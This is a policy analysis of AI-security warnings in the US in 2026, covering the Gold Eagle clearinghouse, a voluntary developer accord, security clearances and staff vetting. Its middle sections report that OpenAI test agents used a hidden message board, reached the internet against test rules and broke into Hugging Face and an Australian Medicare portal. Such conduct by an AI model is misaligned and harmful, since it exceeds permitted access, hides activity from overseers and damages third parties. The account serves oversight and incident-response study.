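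The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws, with companies that volunteer. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* expects an early focus on financial institutions and notes that the clearinghouse is separate from the review of new models. The government's announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (EIN Presswire), said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws by its launch, but did not say how many participants had repaired.

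Gold Eagle should need few clearances for most of its work. If Anthropic's model finds a flaw in software that banks use for transfers, its maker needs the technical details and the banks need the fix. Critics of clearances think the government should give this kind of warning more often.

Companies still have to trust the government with the flaws. At the launch, officials had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A list of serious, unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to foreign hackers. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse, and companies may worry that officials will delay a repair so the agency can use the flaw first. A published rule against such delays would probably reassure companies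 more than giving their executives security clearances would.

Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but does not direct companies to make them. Companies may report fewer flaws to it if the 2015 information-sharing law lapses again.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on how they would control their own models. Anthropic took part despite its dispute with the Pentagon. The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

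By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then, the companies are also to announce a process for checking that their models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They are to adopt minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

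The accord is more open than the August framework, since anyone can see whether a company has met a published deadline. The quality of the work will be harder to judge. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so some may start without a clear standard. None of the reported deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and the company will presumably pay the auditor.

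The White House's statement on the December meeting also repeated an assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and much classified information, so the assessment is reassuring if it is correct. But a bank will want to know which discoveries officials examined and what period they meant by "immediate". A security officer at the bank who holds a clearance might be able to ask, but most of the bank's customers and suppliers could not.

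The next Congress may learn more about the review. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Members of Congress do not need clearances, so the administration could show them the framework and even the classified tests. Members could then judge whether the secrecy was justified, but they could not reveal the classified parts to the developers who were left out in August.

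## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 as a test of emergency response

The White House's framework for reviewing AI models applies when a model is almost ready for release. Two emergencies in 2026 began before that stage, during OpenAI's internal tests of AI agents. In June, an agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In July, a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face waited about nine days to hear from OpenAI, and the Australian government waited 12 weeks.

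A warning can arrive late because nobody has noticed the problem, because a company decides to wait or does not know whom to call, or because the information is classified. A security clearance helps only with the last of these.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a hidden message board, and agents reaching the internet when the tests did not allow it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board, and they restarted the tests after fixing the faults they had found.

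The agents attacked Hugging Face from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, and the company detected and stopped the attack by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. The company did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on an August talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate what its agents had been doing on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own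 test was behind the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It told the public on 21 July.

Reuters gave a slightly different account, which CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* repeated. Reuters' sources said that the two companies did not discuss the hack until around 20 July, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. Both accounts could be right if the 16 July message was a routine question from a customer. OpenAI said Reuters had made several mistakes but would not identify them.

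Much of the timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore does not check how OpenAI handled the signs in May and June, or why it took another week to recognise its own agents.

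The delay in July was mainly a failure of detection, for which OpenAI was partly responsible. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and used it on many training runs, but chose to run these tests without it. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

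A known contact might also have saved a few days. By 16 July, Hugging Face had worked out that the attacker was a swarm of agents that seemed to use a security research tool. If Hugging Face or the FBI could have phoned a duty officer at each large developer and asked whether it was running such tests, OpenAI might have checked sooner. Its agents kept breaking into its own systems until 19 July. But OpenAI knew about Hugging Face's announcement on the day it came out and did not connect it to its own agents, so a phone call might not have been enough.

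Classification does not seem to have delayed anyone. Hugging Face had published its main findings on its website, and the facts it lacked were in OpenAI's own records.

When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from China. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defensive work. If the two companies had arranged this before July, Hugging Face could have used those models from the start.

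### The Medicare portal

The government's side of the Australian case is better documented because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these messages, in Australian time.

Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare statistics portal and read public and non-public files. The government later said that the portal held no personal medical records and that the impact was relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

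OpenAI found the break-in on 11 August, American time, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It was then searching billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for tips from the public about security flaws.

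The agency's security staff saw the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day, a Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two days later.

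The table breaks both cases into separate delays, with the Medicare dates in Australian time.

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: early signs to OpenAI's security incident, late May to 5 July | About 6 weeks | Company decision: staff saw signs, but the tests continued |
| Hugging Face: break-in to OpenAI's security alert, 11 to 19 July | 8 days | Detection |
| Hugging Face: alert to discovery of the link, 19 to 20 July | 1 day | Detection |
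| Medicare: break-in to OpenAI's discovery, 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Detection |
| Medicare: discovery to email, 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | Company decision |
| Medicare: email to first reader, 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Lack of a known contact |
| Medicare: first reader to confirmation, 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Detection: the agency was checking the flaw |
| Medicare: confirmation to the prime minister's office, 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Lack of a known contact within government |

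None of these delays came from secrecy rules, so a clearance would not have shortened any of them. OpenAI sent the Australian government its findings in an ordinary email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready, but their concern was publicity, not classified information.

The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It told the government it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia took only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw, and could have started in August if OpenAI had sent a short note. A company reviewing billions of runs has some reason to avoid false alarms, and OpenAI's own checks may have made the agency's work quicker, though probably not by several weeks.

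The choice of inbox added a much shorter delay, but a better contact would have been easy to arrange. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, but OpenAI emailed an inbox that staff checked once a day. The email offered a briefing about a "security vulnerability", which probably made it look like the tips the agency receives from hobbyists and researchers. If OpenAI had phoned the security centre, officials might have learned sooner that a foreign company's AI agent had been inside a government system.

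### New rules for telling victims

American law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that define the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test meant to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in clearly met all the conditions of the fourth category, especially the higher risk of catastrophe.

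Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with handling an emergency, the law could require a simple notice first and the details later. This would have suited the Medicare case, since OpenAI said it had waited because it did not yet know enough. They also point out that some state laws restrict what state agencies may share about companies' internal use of AI. Those restrictions could delay a future warning, and a federal clearance would not remove them.

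Altman declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. When asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had thought of it as "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

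Kwon said OpenAI now notifies victims immediately, even if it does not fully understand what happened, and then keeps them informed. The week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that Anthropic had found no such cases in Australian government systems and would report one "within a matter of days, or sooner".

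A warning within 48 hours gives a victim a good chance to repair the flaw and find out what it lost, but it would usually come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI's models took only hours to carry out their attack on Hugging Face, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

OpenAI's new internal rules may therefore matter more. When its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which might have helped in early July. Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

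The Australian government set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department, with the Signals Directorate and the country's AI Safety Institute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The government is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome. For now the companies' promises are voluntary, including Kwon's promise to go through "all the right channels". A company's night staff would find a phone number that someone answers at any hour more useful.

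### When the government holds the secret

In both break-ins, the most important facts were in OpenAI's records, so the break-ins offer little evidence about an emergency in which an intelligence agency knows something that a company does not. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes such an emergency as part of its study of how well the American government could cope with AI threats.

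The paper uses a five-step method: name a threat, describe a plausible way it could happen, list how the government might detect it, list how the government might prevent or respond to it, and look for gaps. It applies this method to an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. These scenarios are illustrations and do not show how likely the events are.

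In the theft scenario, an American developer has built a model that can greatly speed up AI research, but plans to pause work on it because its safeguards are not ready. Intelligence agencies find signs that foreign governments know about the model and may try to steal its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A foreign power steals them with an insider's help. The American government can do little because it has no way to recall the copy.

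Wasil and colleagues therefore concentrate on prevention. In their scenario, the developer has invested heavily in security but still cannot keep out a determined state. Agencies and developers have held some workshops but have no close partnership. Wasil and colleagues also criticise the government's National Preparedness Report for omitting AI and call for a clearer division of responsibility between agencies.

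The study makes ten recommendations, including:

- at least one hotline with staff who are trained to recognise an AI emergency
- preparedness plans for particular scenarios, with agreed triggers for using them
- regular drills, and changes to the plans when a drill goes badly
- regular interviews with employees of frontier developers

None of the ten proposes giving company officers security clearances so that agencies can warn them. The study does mention clearances for key staff if the government moves the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory.

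The break-ins of 2026 support some of this advice. An official who interviewed OpenAI's researchers every month might have heard in June about the agents' message board, if someone had thought it worth mentioning. CISA already takes reports of cyber incidents at any hour, but the Medicare case shows why the person who answers must be able to tell an AI emergency from an ordinary software flaw. A hotline is mainly for people who want to tell the government something. To warn a developer, an agency needs its own list of people to call, like the one that the telephone companies' joint centre with the government has kept since the 1980s.

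### An illustration of the first day

Suppose an agency learns at 6 a.m. from an intercepted message that an employee of a frontier developer will copy a model's weights for a foreign intelligence service that evening. The table compares what might happen if nobody at the company has a clearance with what might happen if its chief operating officer has one. The events and times are invented.

| Time | Nobody is cleared | The chief operating officer is cleared |
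|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | The agency starts writing a tearline and asks its head to approve an emergency disclosure. | The agency phones her and asks her to come to a SCIF. |
| 8 a.m. | An official phones the company's security desk and advises it to guard its newest model closely. | She learns that an employee plans to copy the weights that evening. |
| 9 a.m. | Security staff look for outside hackers and find none. | She orders engineers to disconnect the computers that hold the weights, but cannot tell them why. |
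| 3 p.m. | The agency head approves the disclosure, and an official tells the chief executive about the employee. | The computers are still offline. |
| 4 p.m. | The company disconnects the computers. | The agency and the officer discuss what she may tell her lawyers. |

The company keeps its model either way, but the clearance saves seven hours. If the employee had planned to act at noon, only the company with a cleared officer would have stopped him. Secrecy rules cause most of the delay in this hypothetical case, but they did not in either of the real cases.

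The clearance has another advantage if the employee works in security. The vague phone call at 8 a.m. might reach him and prompt him to act early, while the cleared officer would know to keep the order from the employee's team.

An agency could get much of the same benefit without clearing anyone. At 8 a.m. the official could have advised the company to take the weights offline until the next day, which would have revealed little about the source. The chief executive would then have had to decide whether to stop the work of hundreds of researchers because of an unexplained phone call.

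The clearance could also prove useless for ordinary reasons. The officer might be on a flight, the nearest SCIF might be three hours away, or the engineers might refuse to disconnect the computers without an explanation. A second cleared person could step in if the officer were unreachable, but the company and the agency would probably discover the other problems only by practising.

CISA held two exercises with AI companies in 2024, one in Virginia in June and one in San Francisco in September, in which officials and company staff talked through invented cyberattacks involving AI systems. It used the lessons to write a voluntary playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The playbook deals mainly with what companies choose to report and how CISA handles it, so it would be more useful in a case like Hugging Face's than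 in one involving a secret warning.

The agency would have to start a drill for the theft scenario. It could phone the company without notice at 6 a.m. and time how long it takes to reach someone with authority, get that person into a SCIF and disconnect a test computer. The drill would show whether cleared people can meet NIAC's one-hour target for reaching a SCIF. The agency could then repeat the drill with an uncleared executive and an unclassified instruction, and compare the times.

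## Proposals to clear the leaders and staff of AI companies

The main proposals for vetting people at AI companies mostly cover researchers, engineers and security staff, with little about chief executives. Some would let a company hear about foreign plots against it, while others would help it detect spies among its employees. These aims require different kinds of vetting, although supporters often discuss them together.

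### Who would be vetted, and for what

When the White House science office was collecting advice for a national AI plan in March 2025, Anthropic (2025) recommended classified and unclassified channels between American frontier developers and the intelligence agencies. These would work like the information-sharing centres that serve industries such as finance and energy. Companies would use them to report foreign misuse of their models and to receive warnings. Anthropic also asked the government to speed up clearances for "industry professionals", but did not say which ones.

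Anthropic argued that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage American export controls, because the thief would gain the benefit of chips it was not allowed to buy. The company also had an interest in faster vetting, since its facility clearance took 18 months.

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues at the AI security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, proposes much broader vetting. The government would help developers vet and monitor employees and contractors who handle model weights, training data, private code or unpublished research methods. One version would extend the normal clearance process to researchers in sensitive jobs. The other would use selected parts of that process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without giving anyone a clearance.

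Congress has concentrated on companies' security and on sharing information with them. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a July 2025 bill, has two sections on these subjects, neither of which provides for clearances. Section 1621 would require the Pentagon to set up a forum where officials and companies could exchange intelligence about threats to advanced AI systems. Section 1627 would require the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys.

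Section 1627 became law on 18 December 2025, renumbered and reworded, as U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The Senate had wanted the standards to cover "workforce risks", which could have included spies on a developer's staff. The final text mentions only risks "to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense". The Pentagon could still add rules for suppliers' employees, because Congress told it to cover all relevant aspects of security. Gekker and colleagues still described section 1627 as a proposal seven months after this narrower version became law.

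The law is also stricter than the Senate bill because it requires the Pentagon to make contractors follow the new standards, which the bill only allowed. The requirement covers only companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A developer that the Pentagon refuses to deal with could have equally valuable models and be outside the rules.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot under section 701 of the bill. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run the pilot, which would share intelligence and threat information with frontier AI developers. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would write the centre into law and expand its role.

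| Proposal | Who is covered | Who would run it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | "Industry professionals" | Intelligence agencies and developers | Exchanging threat intelligence |
| Senate section 1621, July 2025 | Companies and research institutions | The Pentagon's cyber policy office | Exchanging threat intelligence and security advice |
| Section 1513, enacted December 2025 | Companies supplying AI to the Pentagon | The Pentagon | Protecting the AI it acquires |
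| Senate section 701, 2026 | Frontier developers | The NSA | Sharing threat intelligence |
| The July 2026 agenda | Staff with access to sensitive AI work | Several agencies and the developers | Mainly screening staff against spies |

None of these proposals singles out company officers for clearances, though a chief executive could qualify as an industry professional, and some founders have access to their companies' model weights.

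### How experts ranked the ideas

Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second for importance and background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness. They credit more than 20 leaders and experts, who did different parts of the work. Five gave early interviews that helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen attended a workshop where they added ideas and scored each project's importance, and another seven estimated how much effort each project would take.

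Workshop participants scored importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to -10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Sharing threat intelligence with developers averaged 46.75, second to a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, which averaged 46.89. At most 14 people gave scores, so one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise an average by more than six points. If two people had changed a 5 to a 4, intelligence sharing would have fallen from second place to tenth or lower. The exact ranking therefore means little, but many participants clearly thought the idea very important.

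Background checks averaged 24.20 for importance, and participants disagreed about them more. To estimate cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided each project's importance by the product of the effort it required and one more than the number of existing efforts in the area. Background checks ranked eleventh on this measure but appear tenth in the published list because it omits a project already on the importance list.

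Information sharing also ranks sixth for cost-effectiveness, but that rank comes from a project on reporting incidents, which the researchers had merged with it. Sharing threat intelligence with developers scored 0.14, compared with 0.48 for background checks. Vetting staff is not necessarily a better use of money, because the formula lowers the score of any project that others are already working on, and "effort" includes coordination problems as well as expense.

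Two of the authors own shares in Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to developers and governments, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors declared these interests, and RAND gave the declarations to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The authors acknowledged that Irregular could profit from their recommendations on audits, testing, standards and security partnerships. They did not list background checks, so the declared interests are a weaker reason to doubt that proposal. A greater concern is that the authors found many participants through professional networks, which probably favoured people who already thought AI companies needed much more security.

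### Different jobs, different vetting

Gekker and colleagues write that without proper vetting, companies cannot bid for classified contracts, divide up sensitive work safely or receive classified warnings. They may be right, but no single kind of vetting solves all three problems.

To receive classified threat intelligence, a company needs a few people with personal clearances, a secure room and an agency that accepts their need to know. NIAC's minimum of two people would be a sensible start. They do not have to come from the team that builds the models, and most of their colleagues need no vetting. The Department of Homeland Security's programme can clear them even if their company has no classified contract.

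Classified work also requires a facility clearance and perhaps accredited computers and rooms. The existing system was designed for this work, and a developer that wants Pentagon business has a commercial reason to go through it.

Screening staff for spies has a different purpose, which is to protect the company's own secrets. An engineer who can copy a model's weights is a possible risk even if she never sees a classified document. She does not need a clearance or a nondisclosure agreement with the government, but the company needs to know whether she is who she claims to be, whether a foreign intelligence service has leverage over her, and whether she is moving files she has no reason to access. The company can check some of this itself, but only the government is likely to know that one of her regular contacts is an intelligence officer.

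Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 300 can access its newest model's weights and 40 work on a classified contract. The company may need to clear only two people to receive classified warnings. It must clear the 40 and its key managers to carry out the contract. It must also screen all 300 people with access to the weights, including the foreign citizens who could not get clearances. If it tries to clear all 300, it will wait months for clearances for many people who will never receive classified information, and still leave out some who could steal the model.

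Gekker and colleagues give two examples of the threat. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote technology jobs at American companies. American prosecutors won a conviction against a former Google engineer who took thousands of pages of confidential AI material to help China.

Neither example makes a strong case for full clearances. A company could expose many false identities by meeting new employees in person and checking their documents. Prosecutors said the Google engineer began copying files about three years after he was hired, so a background check when he was hired might have found nothing. Monitoring his file transfers more closely would probably have been more useful. Even thorough government vetting misses some spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

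Developers can also give fewer people access. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, which Gekker and colleagues cite, made this a priority. If our developer reduced the number of people with access from 300 to 60, it would have fewer people to screen, and it could start reducing access without waiting for a government agency.

### Foreign researchers

The largest practical objection is that many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from other countries, and only American citizens can hold clearances. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

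These figures are several years old and show where people studied, not their citizenship. Some of the researchers from China have since become US citizens, and the count includes researchers at universities as well as companies. Even so, a frontier developer probably could not require clearances for all its leading researchers without losing many of them.

The objection matters little for threat warnings, because a company needs only a few citizens it trusts to receive them. It matters more for classified work, where a team may lose its best specialist. Companies already handle this by keeping classified work separate, which can cause delays when the person who understands a fault is not allowed to see it.

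Screening does not have to depend on citizenship. A Canadian engineer could agree to a check of her identity, finances and foreign contacts, and the company could limit her access based on the result. The check would be less reliable if most of her records were abroad, although Canada could help more than an unfriendly country would. Officials might also refuse people just because they have relatives in China. That would exclude many honest people, and a foreign intelligence service could respond by recruiting someone without such relatives.

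American law generally bars employers from rejecting citizens or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. A developer that voluntarily copied the clearance rules could therefore be taken to court. Gekker and colleagues want Congress to decide which companies must vet staff and by what criteria. Managers would then at least know what they may ask.

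### Private lives

Government investigators can ask about debts, drug use, mental health treatment, foreign friends and social media. Some jobs also require a polygraph. People who apply to join the CIA expect this scrutiny, but a mathematician hired to make a chatbot cheaper to run may not. She may also worry that her employer will learn about an illness or an old debt and hold it against her.

Under a lighter form of vetting, an agency could check only for foreign intelligence links and identity fraud, and tell the company whether it had found a serious concern without handing over the file. Because this check would be outside the formal clearance system, it would need its own appeal process for correcting mistakes. Otherwise, an engineer could lose her job because the agency confused her with someone of a similar name who had met a spy.

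Collecting background files also creates a security risk. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. US officials suspected China. A database of the debts, illnesses and foreign relatives of the country's leading AI researchers would be very useful to the foreign intelligence services that vetting is supposed to stop. This is a good argument for asking fewer questions and deleting the answers sooner.

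Gekker and colleagues accept that excessive vetting could slow research and make companies less attractive to talented people. They recommend matching the checks to the sensitivity of each job. This seems right, but managers may put jobs in a higher category than necessary to avoid having to defend a lower one later.

### Openness and whistleblowing

Clearances could also discourage employees from warning the public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers, worried about company confidentiality agreements, signed an open letter asking for the right to raise concerns about AI risks without retaliation. A clearance would add a lifelong promise to the government to protect classified information, backed by criminal law. People with access to compartmented intelligence must usually also submit related writing for review before publishing it.

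A clearance doesn't make everything its holder knows secret. If a cleared researcher finds that her company has hidden a failed safety test, the result normally remains the company's information, and she has the same legal protection for reporting it as an uncleared colleague. But she may hesitate to report it if, for example, the government has told her in a briefing that a foreign service is exploiting the same fault. Her uncleared colleague could publish what he knows, while she would have to describe the test without revealing anything from the briefing, and could lose her clearance and her job if she made a mistake.

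An AI company employee with a security clearance could still go to Congress or an inspector general. Section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill would make this quicker for intelligence whistleblowers by requiring inspectors general to give them security guidance within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the intelligence committees. It is less clear that the section would help an employee whose clearance came from the Department of Homeland Security only so that she could receive warnings. Congress could extend the same help to her.

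The simplest way to protect employees' freedom to speak is to clear few of them. Clearing two employees would leave almost everyone else free to speak, while requiring clearances for every leading researcher would restrict the people best able to explain a danger. Screening for spies needn't restrict anyone's speech, as long as the government keeps it separate from access to secrets.

### Dependence on government favour

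A developer whose officers need clearances has a reason to avoid offending the agencies that sponsor those clearances, so it may accept contract terms it dislikes or keep quiet about a bad policy. Anthropic asked for closer ties with the intelligence agencies in March 2025. Within a year the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, and the company could eventually lose its facility clearance as a result.

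Supporters of clearances can reply that companies already depend on the government for export licences, contracts and much else, and that officials have their own reasons to warn even a company they dislike, since a stolen model would harm the whole country. The continued contact over Mythos supports this view. But it would be better not to rely on officials remembering those reasons during a dispute.

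Congress could reduce the risk of favouritism by separating access to classified warnings from government purchasing. For example, it could require the Department of Homeland Security to sponsor clearances for two people at every developer whose models exceeded a published threshold, and to continue doing so during a contract dispute. The department could still refuse or withdraw a clearance because of the person's conduct, and courts would have little power to overrule it, so some favouritism could remain. The arrangement would also help smaller developers, which otherwise gain less from secret reviews than large companies with cleared staff.

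### Other ways to get a warning through

The table compares a standing clearance for a company officer with five alternatives. Its speed estimates assume that an agency has already decided to warn the company.

| Method | Speed in an emergency | Reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared officer | Hours, after months of vetting | One or two people per company | Vetting, reporting duties and access to a secure room |
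| One-day read-in | Hours to days | The people invited | Travel, officials' time and a lasting duty of secrecy |
| Tearline | Often within a day | Potentially every company at risk | Loss of detail and evidence |
| Cleared security chief with authority from the board | Hours, after months of vetting | One company | Vetting, and some loss of control by the board |
| Information-sharing centre | Minutes to days | All its members | Staff, fees and a secure system |
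| Secondment | Slow to set up, quick afterwards | A few companies | The salary and absence of a skilled employee |

Tearlines reach the most people for the least money, but they leave out evidence a chief executive could see in a read-in without months of vetting.

#### A security chief who can act

A company could have its head of security cleared instead of its chief executive. Security chiefs usually have simpler foreign business ties than founders do, and a company can replace one who fails vetting. However, a security chief may lack the authority to stop an important training run without permission.

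The board could solve much of this in advance by authorising the security chief to take model weights offline for up to 24 hours without giving a reason, and requiring the chief executive's approval for anything longer. The agency would then have a day to read in the chief executive or write a tearline. If the warning proved false, the company would lose a day's work, a loss the board could consider when setting the limit.

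This arrangement seems well suited to a threatened theft, because disconnecting some computers is quick and reversible. It is less suited to withdrawing a popular product or telling investors about a danger, because directors are unlikely to delegate those decisions. The board would also have to trust that the security chief was acting on a real warning. It could ask the agency to confirm, in an unclassified call to one director, that it had briefed the security chief that day.

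#### A centre for AI companies

Anthropic and Gekker et al. both recommend something like the information-sharing centres in other industries. Such a centre could employ a few cleared analysts to receive secret reports and work with the agencies on warnings that every member could use. One analyst could serve dozens of companies, including start-ups like Larkfield that have no cleared staff. Members could also report attacks on their own systems to the centre, which clearing executives does not encourage them to do.

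The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already coordinates some of the leading developers, but Gekker and colleagues think it has too few participants and lacks detailed procedures for sharing security information. They suggest membership fees, different levels of access, and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. They also warn that the centre's records would be a valuable target.

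Earlier programmes give some reasons for caution. The telephone companies' joint centre found that members shared less as more companies joined, and most outside participants left the government's automated service for sharing threat data. An AI centre might do better because it would start with a few developers facing similar threats. But those developers are also rivals, and a company whose model has just been stolen may not want to tell its competitors right away.

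#### Secondments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has run a scheme called Industry 100 since 2017. Company employees work at the centre part-time, often about a day a week, while their employers keep paying them. They undergo security vetting, learn how officials think and tell those officials what would be practical for a company.

Secondees cannot be relied on to warn their own employers, because they still need permission to pass on secrets they learn at the centre. But they can help officials prepare better unclassified instructions for the next emergency. For example, an engineer from an AI developer could explain that "protect the weights" is too vague to be useful, and that officials should tell companies which accounts to suspend.

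Section 605 of the Senate's intelligence bill would send people in the opposite direction, through a fellowship for intelligence employees to gain experience at technology companies and take it back to their agencies. Many fellows would presumably already have clearances, so they wouldn't have to wait for vetting. However, some company staff might suspect that a fellow was there to watch them. Publishing a description of the fellow's job and banning fellows from reporting on colleagues would help.

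Secondments are slow and reach few people, so they are a poor substitute for a warning system. They are better suited to narrowing the part of the trust gap that comes from different working habits, because an official who has spent six months with engineers is more likely to know what engineers need to be told.

### What the government has adopted

So far the government has adopted more of the security rules than of the clearance plans. Section 1513 is law, and Congress required the Pentagon to report on its progress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. A year later, Gekker and colleagues still described such a centre as yet to be established.

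Some developers can use the existing routes to a clearance, but the government's help with screening is less developed. Gekker and colleagues want the NSA's AI centre, working with other agencies, to give developers unclassified advice on how foreign intelligence services recruit or plant employees. This would be cheaper than investigating thousands of people, and companies could share the advice with their foreign staff.

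The NSA pilot was still a proposal when the Senate Intelligence Committee published its report in August 2026. The committee's short description of the pilot does not mention clearances. The NSA could include every frontier developer from the first day if it shared only unclassified reports. To show them the evidence as well, it would first have to decide whom to clear at each company and what to do about a developer that the Pentagon has designated a risk.

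The same bill contains two other measures that might make developers more willing to take part. Section 704 would have the NSA's centre offer outside researchers a place to test the security of AI models, including models not yet on sale. Section 710 would have the NSA's director assess whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose, and which to keep for its own use, works properly for AI. Developers have good reason to want this assessment, but they might find it more convincing if it came from someone other than the NSA, which uses such flaws itself.
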